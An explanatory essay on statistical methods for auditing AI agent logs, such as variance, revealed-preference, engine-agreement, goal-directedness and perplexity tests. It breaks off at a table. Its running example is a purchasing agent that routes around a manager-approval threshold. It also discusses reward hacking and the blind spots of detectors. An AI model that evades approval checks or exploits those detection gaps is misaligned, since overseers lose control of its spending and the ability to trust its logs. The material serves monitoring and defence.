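Simonsohn tested two experiments. In one, shuffled data matched the observed repetition 23 times in 10,000, and in the other, less than once in a million times. Two datasets that should have been clean passed the test. Two of the study's authors asked for a retraction. The test assumes that any decimals can go with any whole number. That is reasonable for measurements from a scale, but a purchasing agent's dollars and cents are parts of the same price, and it may buy the same $493.20 of cartridges every week.

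The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If each of twenty runs has a whole number of tool calls, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a report of 14.32 calls per run is wrong. A companion test, GRIMMER, does the same for standard deviations. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, notes that GRIM is invalid for groups of more than 100, since any average reported to two decimals is then possible. GRIM may help with an agent's written summaries, but anyone who has the log can recompute the average.

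### Too little variation

Suppose runs of an agent normally vary in length with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and 30 runs under suspicion have a standard deviation of only 1 minute. The standard test computes

(n − 1)s²/σ²,

where n is the number of entries, s is their standard deviation and σ is that of the reference distribution. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, this follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and averages n − 1. Here it is 29 × 1/4, or 7.25, against an average of 29. Chance would produce a value this low only about once in 75,000 logs.

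At the 5% level, the test flags a statistic below 17.7, which in this example means a sample standard deviation under about 1.56 minutes. The test would detect a fall in the agent's true standard deviation from 2 minutes to 1.5 about 66% of the time, and a fall to 1 almost every time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that amounts are normally distributed, but purchase amounts often have a long tail. Suppose ordinary orders have a standard deviation of $60, but one order in a hundred costs $2,000 more than usual. The standard deviation of all orders is then about $208. An innocent log of 30 orders has a 74% chance of containing none of the expensive orders, in which case its standard deviation is close to $60 and the test flags it. With 300 orders, the test would still flag about 42% of innocent logs.

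Resampling mostly fixes this. The auditor draws many random sets of 30 orders from a comparison run and checks how often a set varies as little as the log does. Most of these sets also lack an expensive order, so a standard deviation of $60 no longer looks unusual.

### Standard deviations that agree too well

Simonsohn developed another variance test in 2013 for experiments with several groups. Each group's standard deviation is an estimate, so the values should differ somewhat between groups even if the underlying variation is the same. The typical error in each estimate is about σ/√(2n), where σ is the true standard deviation and n is the group size. Someone who invents a results table may remember to vary the averages but write nearly the same standard deviation for every group.

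In one study by the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters, three groups of 15 people had standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. These differ by about 1 at most, although the sampling error of a standard deviation is typically about 4.6 for groups of that size. Hartgerink recounts that Simonsohn simulated 100,000 sets of three groups and found agreement this close in only 1.21% of them. One such result is weak evidence, since about one in 80 honest studies would show the same agreement, but it was a reason to ask for the raw data. Smeesters said the data no longer existed. According to Crone and Green, he admitted to leaving out data to reach significance and resigned after a university investigation.

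The comparison makes sense only for groups that are expected to vary equally. There is no reason to expect an agent's spending on toner and on furniture to have the same standard deviation, so pooling them would make the test meaningless.

### Groups that are too alike

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, checked medical trials for patient groups that were too similar. In a randomized trial, chance alone decides which patients get the treatment, so any differences between the groups at the start, such as in age or weight, are due to chance. The p-values for these differences should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many p-values close to 1 mean that the groups are more alike than random assignment would normally make them.

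Hartgerink describes a similar test, the reversed Fisher method, which adds up −2 ln(1 − p) over k comparisons and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Five comparisons with p-values of 0.95 give a sum of 30 on 10 degrees of freedom. A sum that large would occur by chance about nine times in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but baseline measurements are often correlated. For example, patients who weigh more tend to have larger waists and higher blood pressure. In the extreme case where five measurements always give the same p-value, the test flags every trial in which that value exceeds 0.84, so its false-positive rate is 16% instead of 5%.

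Carlisle applied his own method to 5,087 trials. A strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of those that had not been retracted, according to Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. If they were all honest, the screening wrongly cast suspicion on about 80 trials, but some may well be fraudulent, so 1.6% is not a measured false-positive rate. Mo and colleagues also cite an audit of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, in which editors had the data for each patient and found false data in 44% of the trials. The two sets of trials are not comparable, but the audit suggests that individual records can reveal a lot, and an auditor with an agent's log has individual records.

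### Comparing the sites of a clinical trial

Large clinical trials recruit patients at many hospitals that all follow the same protocol. In central statistical monitoring, a statistician compares each hospital's data with the data from all the others. The other hospitals supply the reference distribution, so the statistician does not have to derive one from theory. This monitoring is the closest human equivalent to comparing many agents that do similar work.

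*Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 papers on the method. In central statistical monitoring, statisticians compare averages, standard deviations, digit frequencies and the correlations between variables. Repeated measurements that vary too little are a common warning sign. If a nurse invents a patient's blood pressure for six visits, the readings may stay closer together than real ones would.

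Running many tests on many sites produces too many results to read individually, so some monitors combine them into a data inconsistency score. A simplified version of the score is the weighted geometric mean of a site's p-values, with weights that reflect how strongly the tests are correlated. With equal weights, p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.50 give a score of 0.06, while an ordinary site would score around 0.37. Monitors can then visit the sites with the lowest scores first. Without such a ranking, a firm that ran ten tests at the 5% level on each of 200 innocent agents would expect 100 false alarms.

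Honest clinical data can be inconsistent with Benford's law. Most adults, for example, have a systolic blood pressure between 100 and 199, so nearly every honest reading begins with 1. Fronc and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such inconsistency implies fraud.

For agents, the main weakness of the method is that the "sites" may be copies of one model. Mo and colleagues point out that a trial at a single hospital has no other site for comparison. A firm that runs 200 copies of the same agent with the same prompt has a similar problem. Comparing the copies can reveal one that behaves differently from the rest, perhaps because one department set a tighter limit, but it can't reveal a pattern that all 200 share.

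### How the tests did against known fakes

Hartgerink and three colleagues ran the best direct comparison of these tests, first published in 2019 as *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*. They paid researchers to invent data and offered a bonus for the fakes that were hardest to detect.

In the first experiment, 39 researchers invented averages and standard deviations for four studies of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories that had run the same studies. In the second, 28 researchers invented results for individual participants in a Stroop test, which measures how quickly people name the color of a printed word. Hartgerink and colleagues compared the invented results with genuine data from 21 sources.

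The table shows how many datasets each test flagged. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine dataset, so guessing would give 50%. The significance level was 5% for the last-digit test and 1% for the others.

| Test | Fakes flagged | Genuine datasets flagged | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: variance, comparing only like with like | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 | 83% |
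| Anchoring: variance, all groups pooled | 39 of 39 | 36 of 36 | 54% |
| Anchoring: reversed Fisher, differences between the sexes | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 | 50% |
| Stroop: Benford's law, average times for matching colors | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 | 4% |
| Stroop: last digits | at most 2 of 28 | at most 2 of 21 | 38–51% |
| Stroop: variance | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 | 100% |

The digit tests failed to pick out the invented data. A ranking accuracy of 4% means that the invented response times nearly always fitted Benford's law better than the real ones did. This is unsurprising, because response times cover a narrow range and the law does not apply to them. The narrow range does not explain why the last-digit test also failed. It failed because the researchers' invented last digits fitted the expected pattern about as well as the real ones did.

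The reversed Fisher method flagged six of 36 genuine datasets at a threshold that should have flagged about one in a hundred. Hartgerink says the p-values it combined may not have been independent.

The variance tests did much better, but only with the right reference. The pooled version treated distances in miles and numbers of births as if they varied equally, and it flagged everything. When the test compared only like with like, it caught 23% of the fakes without a false alarm. (With 36 genuine datasets, a true false-positive rate of up to about 10% could still have produced none.)

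On the Stroop data, the variance test gave every dataset, genuine or fabricated, a p-value of 0.006 or less. An auditor relying on the p-values alone would have flagged them all. Comparing the results with those from genuine data could have separated the two groups perfectly, even though 19 of the 28 fabricators had used random number generators. Hartgerink cautions that this perfect separation is probably specific to the sample. The 2019 paper recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic and argues against widespread automatic screening.

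Crone tested different tools on 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data, with 366 similar papers as controls. GRIM did no better than chance, as 98.0% of the averages in the retracted papers passed, compared with 98.5% in the controls. The reversed Fisher method flagged none of the retracted papers and about 3% of the controls. Crone often had to estimate group sizes from the study design, which would make any real difference in the GRIM results harder to detect. Even with exact group sizes, GRIM would always miss a fabricator who invents the individual data and lets software compute the averages.

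The only tool that worked for Crone was based on the size of the reported effects. The median effect was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the controls. In Hartgerink's Stroop experiment, 25 of the 28 invented effects fell outside the range of the genuine ones. Both sets of fabricators were trying to show an effect and made it too large. An agent under pressure to reach a target might do the same, so an auditor should first check whether its results are too good compared with those of similar agents, and then whether they are too regular.

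### The number habits of language models

Language models choose numbers unevenly even when nothing rewards them for it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of cases. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of cases. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. Models from five other families also favored certain numbers, though not always the same ones.

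When asked for random decimals between 0 and 1 in the same experiment, the model gave answers with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for uniform numbers. With 200 answers, the variance statistic is about 29 on 199 degrees of freedom, which is overwhelming evidence of under-dispersion. This happened without any limit or reward, because the model tended to choose numbers near the middle.

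These habits seem to come largely from the training that turns a raw text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models chose numbers less evenly than their base models in all 15 usable pairs. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that assistant models also repeat numbers too rarely in a sequence. Ten random digits are all different only about once in 2,750 times, so a lack of repeats is another kind of excessive regularity.

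A third habit is choosing round numbers. When models gave investment advice in *One Size Fits None* (2026), 89% to 100% of the percentages they allocated were multiples of 5, although the prompts did not ask for round numbers. With web search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 models but only to 96% for GPT-4o. A last-digit test would flag all of these logs. It might also show a change in behavior when an operator had only switched on web search.

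*Benford's Curse* reports that a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text closely follows Benford's law. It also reports that when models made numerical errors, the first wrong digit tended to be small, in roughly the proportions the law predicts. If the amounts an agent invents show the same bias, a Benford test could easily miss them, just as it could miss amounts invented by a human fraudster who knows the law.

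An agent's tendency to pick certain numbers, such as 42, has little effect on a price it copies from a catalogue. It matters more for numbers the model chooses itself, such as bids, order quantities, estimates and waiting times. Human data make a poor reference distribution for those numbers. In the auction experiments of *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), agents set the lowest price at which they would sell. Their average stayed between 20 and 26 once there were more than four bidders, while people kept raising theirs, to nearly 40 with ten bidders. Without special prompting, the agents' decisions also varied less than people's.

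### Tables that models invent

Regularity can still help expose numbers that a model has made up. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 research papers with invented results and compared their tables with those in 1,012 human papers on similar topics. The invented tables repeated values more often, had more columns that rose or fell steadily, and used fewer decimal places. Real tables had more uneven gains and more consistent arithmetic between neighboring values.

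Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on such features and a measure of how surprising the digits were to a language model compared with the surrounding labels. They set it to flag about 5% of human papers. It caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers in a held-out test set, but only 21.8% of papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model not used in training, at the same false-positive rate.

A good part of the first figure may come from how GPT-4o lays out tables rather than from the numbers in them. A simpler classifier that used only layout, such as the number of rows and columns, caught 85.1% of the GPT-4o papers. One that used only digit frequencies and decimal places caught 70.3%, so the numbers clearly carry some information. An auditor who borrowed this method would have to retrain it for each new model, and would learn whether a model had invented the figures but not whether a limit had led it to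 do so.

### When variation disappears

Groups of capable agents can lose almost all their variation even when no limit is imposed on them. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, studied this in a pre-registered experiment, publishing the predictions and decision rules before the runs they covered. Twenty agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. They earned a reward that peaked at position 12, a bonus for choosing position 0, and a small bonus for choosing positions near other agents.

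Qian wanted to see how the agents' average position responded to the size of the reward and the bonus. The planned analysis required the agents' positions to have a variance of at least 5.31. Agents scattered evenly over the positions would have a variance of 21.25. In 72 runs, the highest variance was 4.85 and the median was 0.00. Whenever the bonus at position 0 was larger than the reward at position 12, all 20 agents sat at position 0 in every round that Qian measured.

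A variance test that used an even scatter as its reference would flag these runs. That would be correct in the sense that the agents were maximizing their payoff, but the payoff contained no limit. Too little variation is therefore evidence that an agent is optimizing, but only weak evidence that it is optimizing against a particular limit.

The experiment was a small game with one model, in which agents could see their neighbors and earned more by joining them. Agents that work separately may vary more. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents running on a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed scattered almost at random whatever the payoffs. So a firm that replaced a weak model with a strong one might see the variation in its logs shrink sharply even though every limit stayed the same.

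Qian also found that where the agents ended up could depend on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, the agents settled around position 12 in seven of eight runs and close to position 0 in the other. The agents varied little within a run, but runs with identical settings could differ widely. An auditor who made only one comparison run could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a limit.

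If the auditor has several comparison runs, a rank test avoids most of the assumptions that caused problems in the human tests. The auditor computes the standard deviation of the same quantity in the suspect log and in 19 comparison runs of equal length. If the suspect log came from the same process, it would have the smallest standard deviation of the 20 only 5% of the time. This holds for any continuous distribution, including one with a long tail. In the earlier example with 30 entries, where the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1.5, the rank test would have about 60% power, close to the chi-square test's 66%.

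The rank test needs some natural variation. If the agent orders the same 12 cartridges at $493.20 in every run, all 20 standard deviations are zero and the test is uninformative. The auditor also has to keep the model version, the prompt and the randomness setting the same across all runs, since changing any of these can narrow a distribution as much as a limit does.

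## Comparing an agent's choices with those of an optimizer

Besides looking for bunching and under-dispersion, which are side effects of optimization, an auditor can compare an agent's choices directly with those an optimizer would make. Economists do this with consumers' purchases, chess officials with players' moves, and AI researchers with the actions of agents. These tests can separate purposeful choices from random ones, but a capable agent's choices should resemble an optimizer's even if the agent follows every rule.

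### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose the purchasing agent has $10 a day to spend on pens and notebooks. On Monday pens cost $1 and notebooks $2, and it buys 2 pens and 4 notebooks. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 pens and 2 notebooks. It spends $10 each day, but on either day the other day's basket would have cost only $8. Monday's choice implies that it prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's, even with $2 left over, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite. If more is always better for the agent, no single ranking of baskets can explain both choices.

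The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the agent bought A when it could have afforded B, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. In either case, the axiom requires that A cost at least as much as B when the agent bought B.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom exactly when some utility function explains all of them. Such a function gives each basket a score that rises with the quantities in it, and the agent always picks the highest-scoring basket it can afford. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if the choices satisfy the axiom, no further test of the same data can reject the idea that the agent is maximizing something. But many utility functions may fit the same choices.

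Few people satisfy the axiom perfectly. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment in which only 20 subjects, or 13%, had no violations, and the median subject had ten. Economists therefore use Afriat's efficiency index to measure how serious the violations are. They multiply every budget by the same factor, at most 1, when judging what the agent could have afforded. The index is the largest factor at which the violations disappear, so a consistent agent scores 1. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8.

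A high score means little if almost any choices would get one. Bronars's power check, proposed in 1987, replaces the real choices with random points on the same budget lines and counts how often these violate the axiom. With only the two purchases above, random choices would violate it one time in nine, because each choice must fall within the third of its budget line that the agent could also afford on the other day, and the probability that both do is 1/3 × 1/3.

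If an auditor treats a pass as a sign of optimization, the other 89% is the test's false-positive rate for agents that choose at random. Observing more purchases reduces this rate, but agents that aren't optimizing rarely choose at random. Even a three-line script that always spends half its budget on each good passes perfectly, because these choices maximize the product of the two quantities.

### Language models with a budget

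In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 decisions. In each decision, it divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or for someone else, and meat or tomatoes. GPT-3.5 completed 100 sets for each pair, and 347 people took part in a parallel experiment. Simulated random choosers violated the axiom 99.9% of the time, so a chooser was unlikely to pass the test by chance. The table gives the average efficiency index.

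| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Always putting 50 points on each good would also have scored 1. Chen and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its price rose, but an even split would also pass that check. The preferences they fitted are better evidence against such a habit, because they imply that when a good's relative price doubled, GPT-3.5 cut its relative quantity to about a quarter, whereas an even split would only have halved it.

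Stating prices as points per unit instead of units per point left the available choices unchanged but lowered the scores sharply. People's scores fell less. A firm that changed how a shopping tool displays prices might therefore see its agent's score fall even though the agent's goals were the same.

Stronger models seem less sensitive to format. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 on both, while two much smaller models averaged between 0.953 and 0.994. Only the smaller models became less consistent when they were asked for all 25 decisions at once or offered fixed options. Assigning personas made no difference, although Andrews cites another 2025 study in which expert personas substantially reduced consistency.

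Consistency also depends on what the choices are about. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the moral choices of 39 models with randomized data. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of the randomized datasets, and about two would be expected to do so by chance.

More recent models can be consistent on one kind of question and contradict themselves on another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each of seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. A 2026 forum post, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes 25,920 queries to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models. The models often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one in a separate session, even at their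 highest reasoning settings. An agent like this might look consistent in a log of purchases until an auditor added the prices it had quoted to sellers.

It is also difficult to define a working agent's budget, which the axiom requires. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budget sets. A purchasing log may omit the offers the agent passed over, and the agent orders for departments whose needs change. If the office needed notebooks on Monday and pens on Tuesday, the contradictory purchases above would be sensible.

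An auditor can avoid some of this by specifying the utility function in advance. *EcoAgent-Bench* subtracts the cost of a run from a reward for a correct answer and treats any run over budget as infinitely bad. Under that score, it was a mistake for the tested models to spend more as their budgets grew. Moving toward a limit can therefore indicate poor optimization as well as strong optimization.

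### Agreement with a chess engine

Chess officials can compare a player's moves with those of a chess engine, a reference optimizer of a kind that auditors of AI agents usually lack. Engines play far better than any person, so a player who secretly uses one will tend to choose its preferred moves. A match doesn't prove cheating, however, because strong players often find the same moves unaided, and some positions have only one reasonable move.

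During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's team published figures on how often Vladimir Kramnik's moves matched those of the engine Fritz 9. According to *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, it was unclear how long Fritz had spent on each move or how many moves were forced. Without those facts, nobody could say how often an honest player of Kramnik's strength would have matched the engine.

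Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, built a model that estimates this rate. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, gives expected agreement with the engine Stockfish 16 as 39% for a player rated 1400, about 50% near 2100, and 61% at 2800. Regan's full test goes further and sets an expectation for each position, which takes hours of computing per game. It has four steps:

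- The engine scores the possible moves in a position.
- A model with two fitted parameters, for sensitivity and consistency, converts the gaps between those scores into rᵢ, the probability that a player of the given rating finds the engine's top move in position i.
- Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of matches.
- The difference between the actual number M and the expected number, divided by its standard deviation, is the z-score:

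z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ).

Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 300 moves and has an even chance of matching the engine on each. The expected number of matches is 150, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A z-score of 5 requires at least 194 matches, or 65%, which is more than a 2800-rated player would normally achieve. If the positions were unusually easy, the expected number would be higher and 194 matches would give a lower z-score. Regan says this drop is the most common outcome when a player who stood out in a quick initial screening gets the full test.

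The *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) of FIDE, the international chess federation, combine this test with two others based on move quality. A combined z-score above the threshold creates a presumption of cheating, which the player must rebut. The table shows how many innocent performances would reach each score by chance.

| z-score | FIDE's use | Chance for an innocent player | Expected in 100,000 innocent performances |
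|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | Supports other evidence | 1 in 160 | 620 |
| 4.00 | None | 1 in 32,000 | 3 |
| 4.25 | Threshold for online chess | 1 in 94,000 | 1 |
| 5.00 | Threshold for chess in person | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

The thresholds are this high partly because Regan screens so many players. FIDE's prize events produce close to 100,000 player performances a year, so about three innocent players would exceed a z-score of 4 by chance annually. Cheating is also rare in person. Regan puts the rate at around one in 10,000, which would mean about ten cheats among 100,000 performances. Even if the test caught all ten, roughly a quarter of the players above 4 would be innocent. Online, where the estimated rate is about one in 50, a lower threshold gives similar confidence.

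The tiny probabilities in the table depend on the model being accurate far into the tail of the distribution. At 100,000 performances a year, directly confirming the rate at 5.00 would take decades of games known to be honest.

FIDE's rules do not state the test's power. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan discusses the criticism that the method may miss players who get help on only a few critical moves, since these barely change a total over hundreds of moves. Turk and Polson add in *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) that the z-score does not depend on the order of good and bad moves. A normal score is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Regan analyzed Hans Niemann's play for the organizers of a St. Louis tournament and found that it looked normal, but TIME reported that he was not exonerating Niemann.

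### From chess moves to purchases

In chess, high agreement with an engine can justify an accusation of cheating because people have limited skill and the rules forbid outside help. Neither condition holds for most AI agents. Operators want them to make the best available choice, and a new model may simply be better than the last one.

An auditor can still adapt the method by comparing two reference optimizers and examining only the decisions where they disagree. Suppose one always picks the offer worth most to the firm, and the other picks the best offer at $500 or less. They disagree on the 40 of 200 requests where the best offer costs more than $500. In long comparison runs without the approval threshold, the agent picks the cheaper offer in 30% of such cases. In the log under review, it does so in 22 of the 40. The expected number is 12 and the standard deviation is 2.9, so the z-score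 is about 3.45.

That would be good evidence that the agent responds to the threshold. The other 160 decisions can't provide such evidence, however closely they match an optimizer, because both optimizers make the same choice in each of them.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

AI researchers have proposed a more general score that does not require an agent to be nearly perfect. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat an agent as directed toward a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict its actions. For a single decision, the calculation is as follows:

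- Choose a candidate goal and give each possible outcome a utility.
- Predict each action with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β is the strength of the pursuit.
- Choose the β that best predicts the agent's actual behavior.
- Take the average log probability of its actions under this prediction, and subtract the average under random guessing.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and it moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats, and one that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69. (A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the goal predicts its behavior equally well with a negative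 β.)

For the purchasing agent, suppose each request has 20 offers, of which ten cost $500 or less. The auditor's candidate goal is to avoid the manager's queue. An agent that always picks one of those ten scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats per order, the highest possible score for this goal. But an agent that always buys the cheapest offer gets the same score, even if it has no information about the manager. The auditor would discover the mistake only by testing the goal of spending as little as possible, on which the second agent scores ln 20, or 3.0.

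The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. If 19 of the 20 offers cost $500 or less, an agent that always avoids the queue scores only 0.05. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small simulated grid, where a perfect agent's score fell as they enlarged the target area.

They also note that the auditor must be able to run different policies in the agent's environment, so a log alone is not enough, and that the result depends on which outcomes the auditor measures. For example, an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation counts as fully goal-directed if the measured outcomes are its own actions. Their experiments used only simple simulated agents, and they warn that the computation may be impractical for larger problems.

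An agent may also score low because it lacks the skill to reach its goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate skill from effort. They measure a model's skill on small subtasks, estimate what it could achieve by using that skill fully, and place its actual result on a scale from random behavior (0) to full use (1). For example, in a task where randomly stacking two blocks gives a 15 cm tower, a model might be able to build a 17 cm tower by using its skill fully. If it builds a 16 cm tower, it scores 0.5.

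Most of the eight models in the study did not use their skills fully. When a model had to measure blocks as part of a larger task, it took fewer measurements than when measuring was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The study also covered only goals stated in the prompt, while auditors often worry about unstated goals.

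### Inferring the wrong goal

A goal can seem to explain behavior that has another cause. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through simulated grids toward a target. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes to the target were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. It may have learned from its training text that keys in such puzzles tend to matter, but an observer might conclude that it wanted keys.

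*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because one can always describe a goal more finely. Winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time are different goals, but a quick win fits both. Likewise, an agent that buys a $489 chair may want a cheap chair, a chair under $500, or a chair under whatever the threshold is.

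Their conclusion seems too strong for an auditor's purposes. A firm that raises the threshold to $550 can distinguish those three goals reasonably well, even if countless finer descriptions of the goal remain possible. Arghal and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an observer who can design the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal. The result assumes that the agent maximizes utility perfectly and behaves the same way in new settings, assumptions they consider unlikely to hold for language models. Experiments can therefore rule out particular goals more easily than they can prove one correct.

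Correctly identifying an agent's goal doesn't show whether the agent had permission to pursue it. Andrews stresses that a model can be perfectly coherent and still have a terrible utility function. Passing a coherence test would be evidence of misconduct only if agents that break the rules passed more often than capable agents that follow them, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

Operators can also create a preference on purpose. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained an open model to have chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. A firm could presumably train a purchasing agent to prefer orders under $500 in the same way. An auditor who found that preference would need the firm's instructions and training records to learn where it came from.

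## Action sequences, timing and trained anomaly detectors

The order and timing of an agent's actions can reveal patterns that the amounts do not. In the purchasing log, the system held an order for a $538 chair, and 28 seconds later the agent bought a $489 one. That could be a sensible reaction to a delay, but an agent that does it after nearly every held order has probably found a routine for avoiding the manager. A detector trained on labelled runs can check for many such patterns at once, but it may instead learn other differences between those runs, such as the task, the model or the wording of the agent's messages.

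### Turning a log into features

A feature is a number, or a list of numbers, that a detector can compare across runs. The purchasing log could supply several:

- **Action counts.** The agent made one search and five orders.
- **Three-action sequences.** A window of three actions that slides along the log finds "search, order, order" once and "order, order, order" three times. Adding the result to each action is more informative, because it separates held orders from accepted ones.
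- **Repetition.** The agent placed the order for 12 cartridges twice with identical arguments.
- **Pauses.** The shortest gap between actions was the 28 seconds after the held order. The others ranged from 89 seconds to 2 hours 44 minutes.
- **Embeddings.** A neural network reads the log as text and turns it into a list of perhaps 128 numbers, so that similar runs get similar lists. Nobody can easily say what each number means.

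Pauses are difficult to interpret because they include the time the model spends writing, delays from load on the provider's servers, the running time of the tool and the wait for the next request. A faster server could suddenly shorten every pause. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by comparing pauses after held orders with pauses after accepted orders in the same log, since a change of server affects both. There appear to be no published error rates for such a test on agent logs.

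### Measuring how surprising a sequence is

A Markov model of actions predicts each action from the ones just before it. With two preceding actions, the probability that c follows a and b is the number of times "a, b, c" occurs in ordinary runs, divided by the number of times anything follows "a, b". The perplexity of a new run is then

PPL = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of predicted actions. A perplexity of 4 means that the actions were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, flag a run if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the average for normal runs.

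Suppose a purchasing agent's log records only searches, accepted orders and held orders. In ordinary runs, the agent leaves a held order for the manager and searches for the next item. The run under review goes search, held, accepted, search, held, accepted, search, accepted.

| Preceding two actions | Next action | Probability in ordinary runs | −log₂ of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| search, held | accepted | 0.05 | 4.32 |
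| held, accepted | search | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| accepted, search | held | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| search, held | accepted | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| held, accepted | search | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| accepted, search | accepted | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The last column averages 2.16, so the perplexity is 2^2.16, or about 4.5. If ordinary runs have an average perplexity of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 2.7, so the test flags the run.

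The test would miss the same behavior in a longer log. If two quick reorders, each with a probability of 0.05, occur among 60 predicted actions, and the other 58 each have a probability of 0.80, the perplexity is only 1.37. An auditor can avoid this by computing perplexity in short windows, but this creates many more chances of a false alarm.

A sequence that never occurred in the ordinary runs makes the perplexity infinite, because the model gives it a probability of zero. With 20 kinds of action there are 8,000 possible three-action sequences, and most will never occur in a modest set of ordinary runs. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count, but the perplexity then depends partly on that number.

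The threshold of two standard deviations gives a false-positive rate of 2.3% if perplexities are normally distributed. For other distributions it could be as high as 20%. Setting the threshold directly from ordinary runs is safer, for example at the value that 5% of them exceed.

The rule also flags only high perplexity, but optimization often makes an agent more predictable. An agent that has settled on one efficient routine of common actions will have unusually low perplexity, so the rule would not flag it. An auditor looking for optimization pressure should check for both unusually high and unusually low perplexity.

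### Six detectors on simulated agents

Shihab and colleagues combined the perplexity test with five other detectors and tried the combination in 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and walking robots, with five learning algorithms. The agents were policies trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes (single runs) and judged that 21.3% involved reward hacking.

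The table shows what each detector checks and how well the combination performs when that detector is removed. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are hacks, and recall is another name for power.

| Detector | What it checks | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
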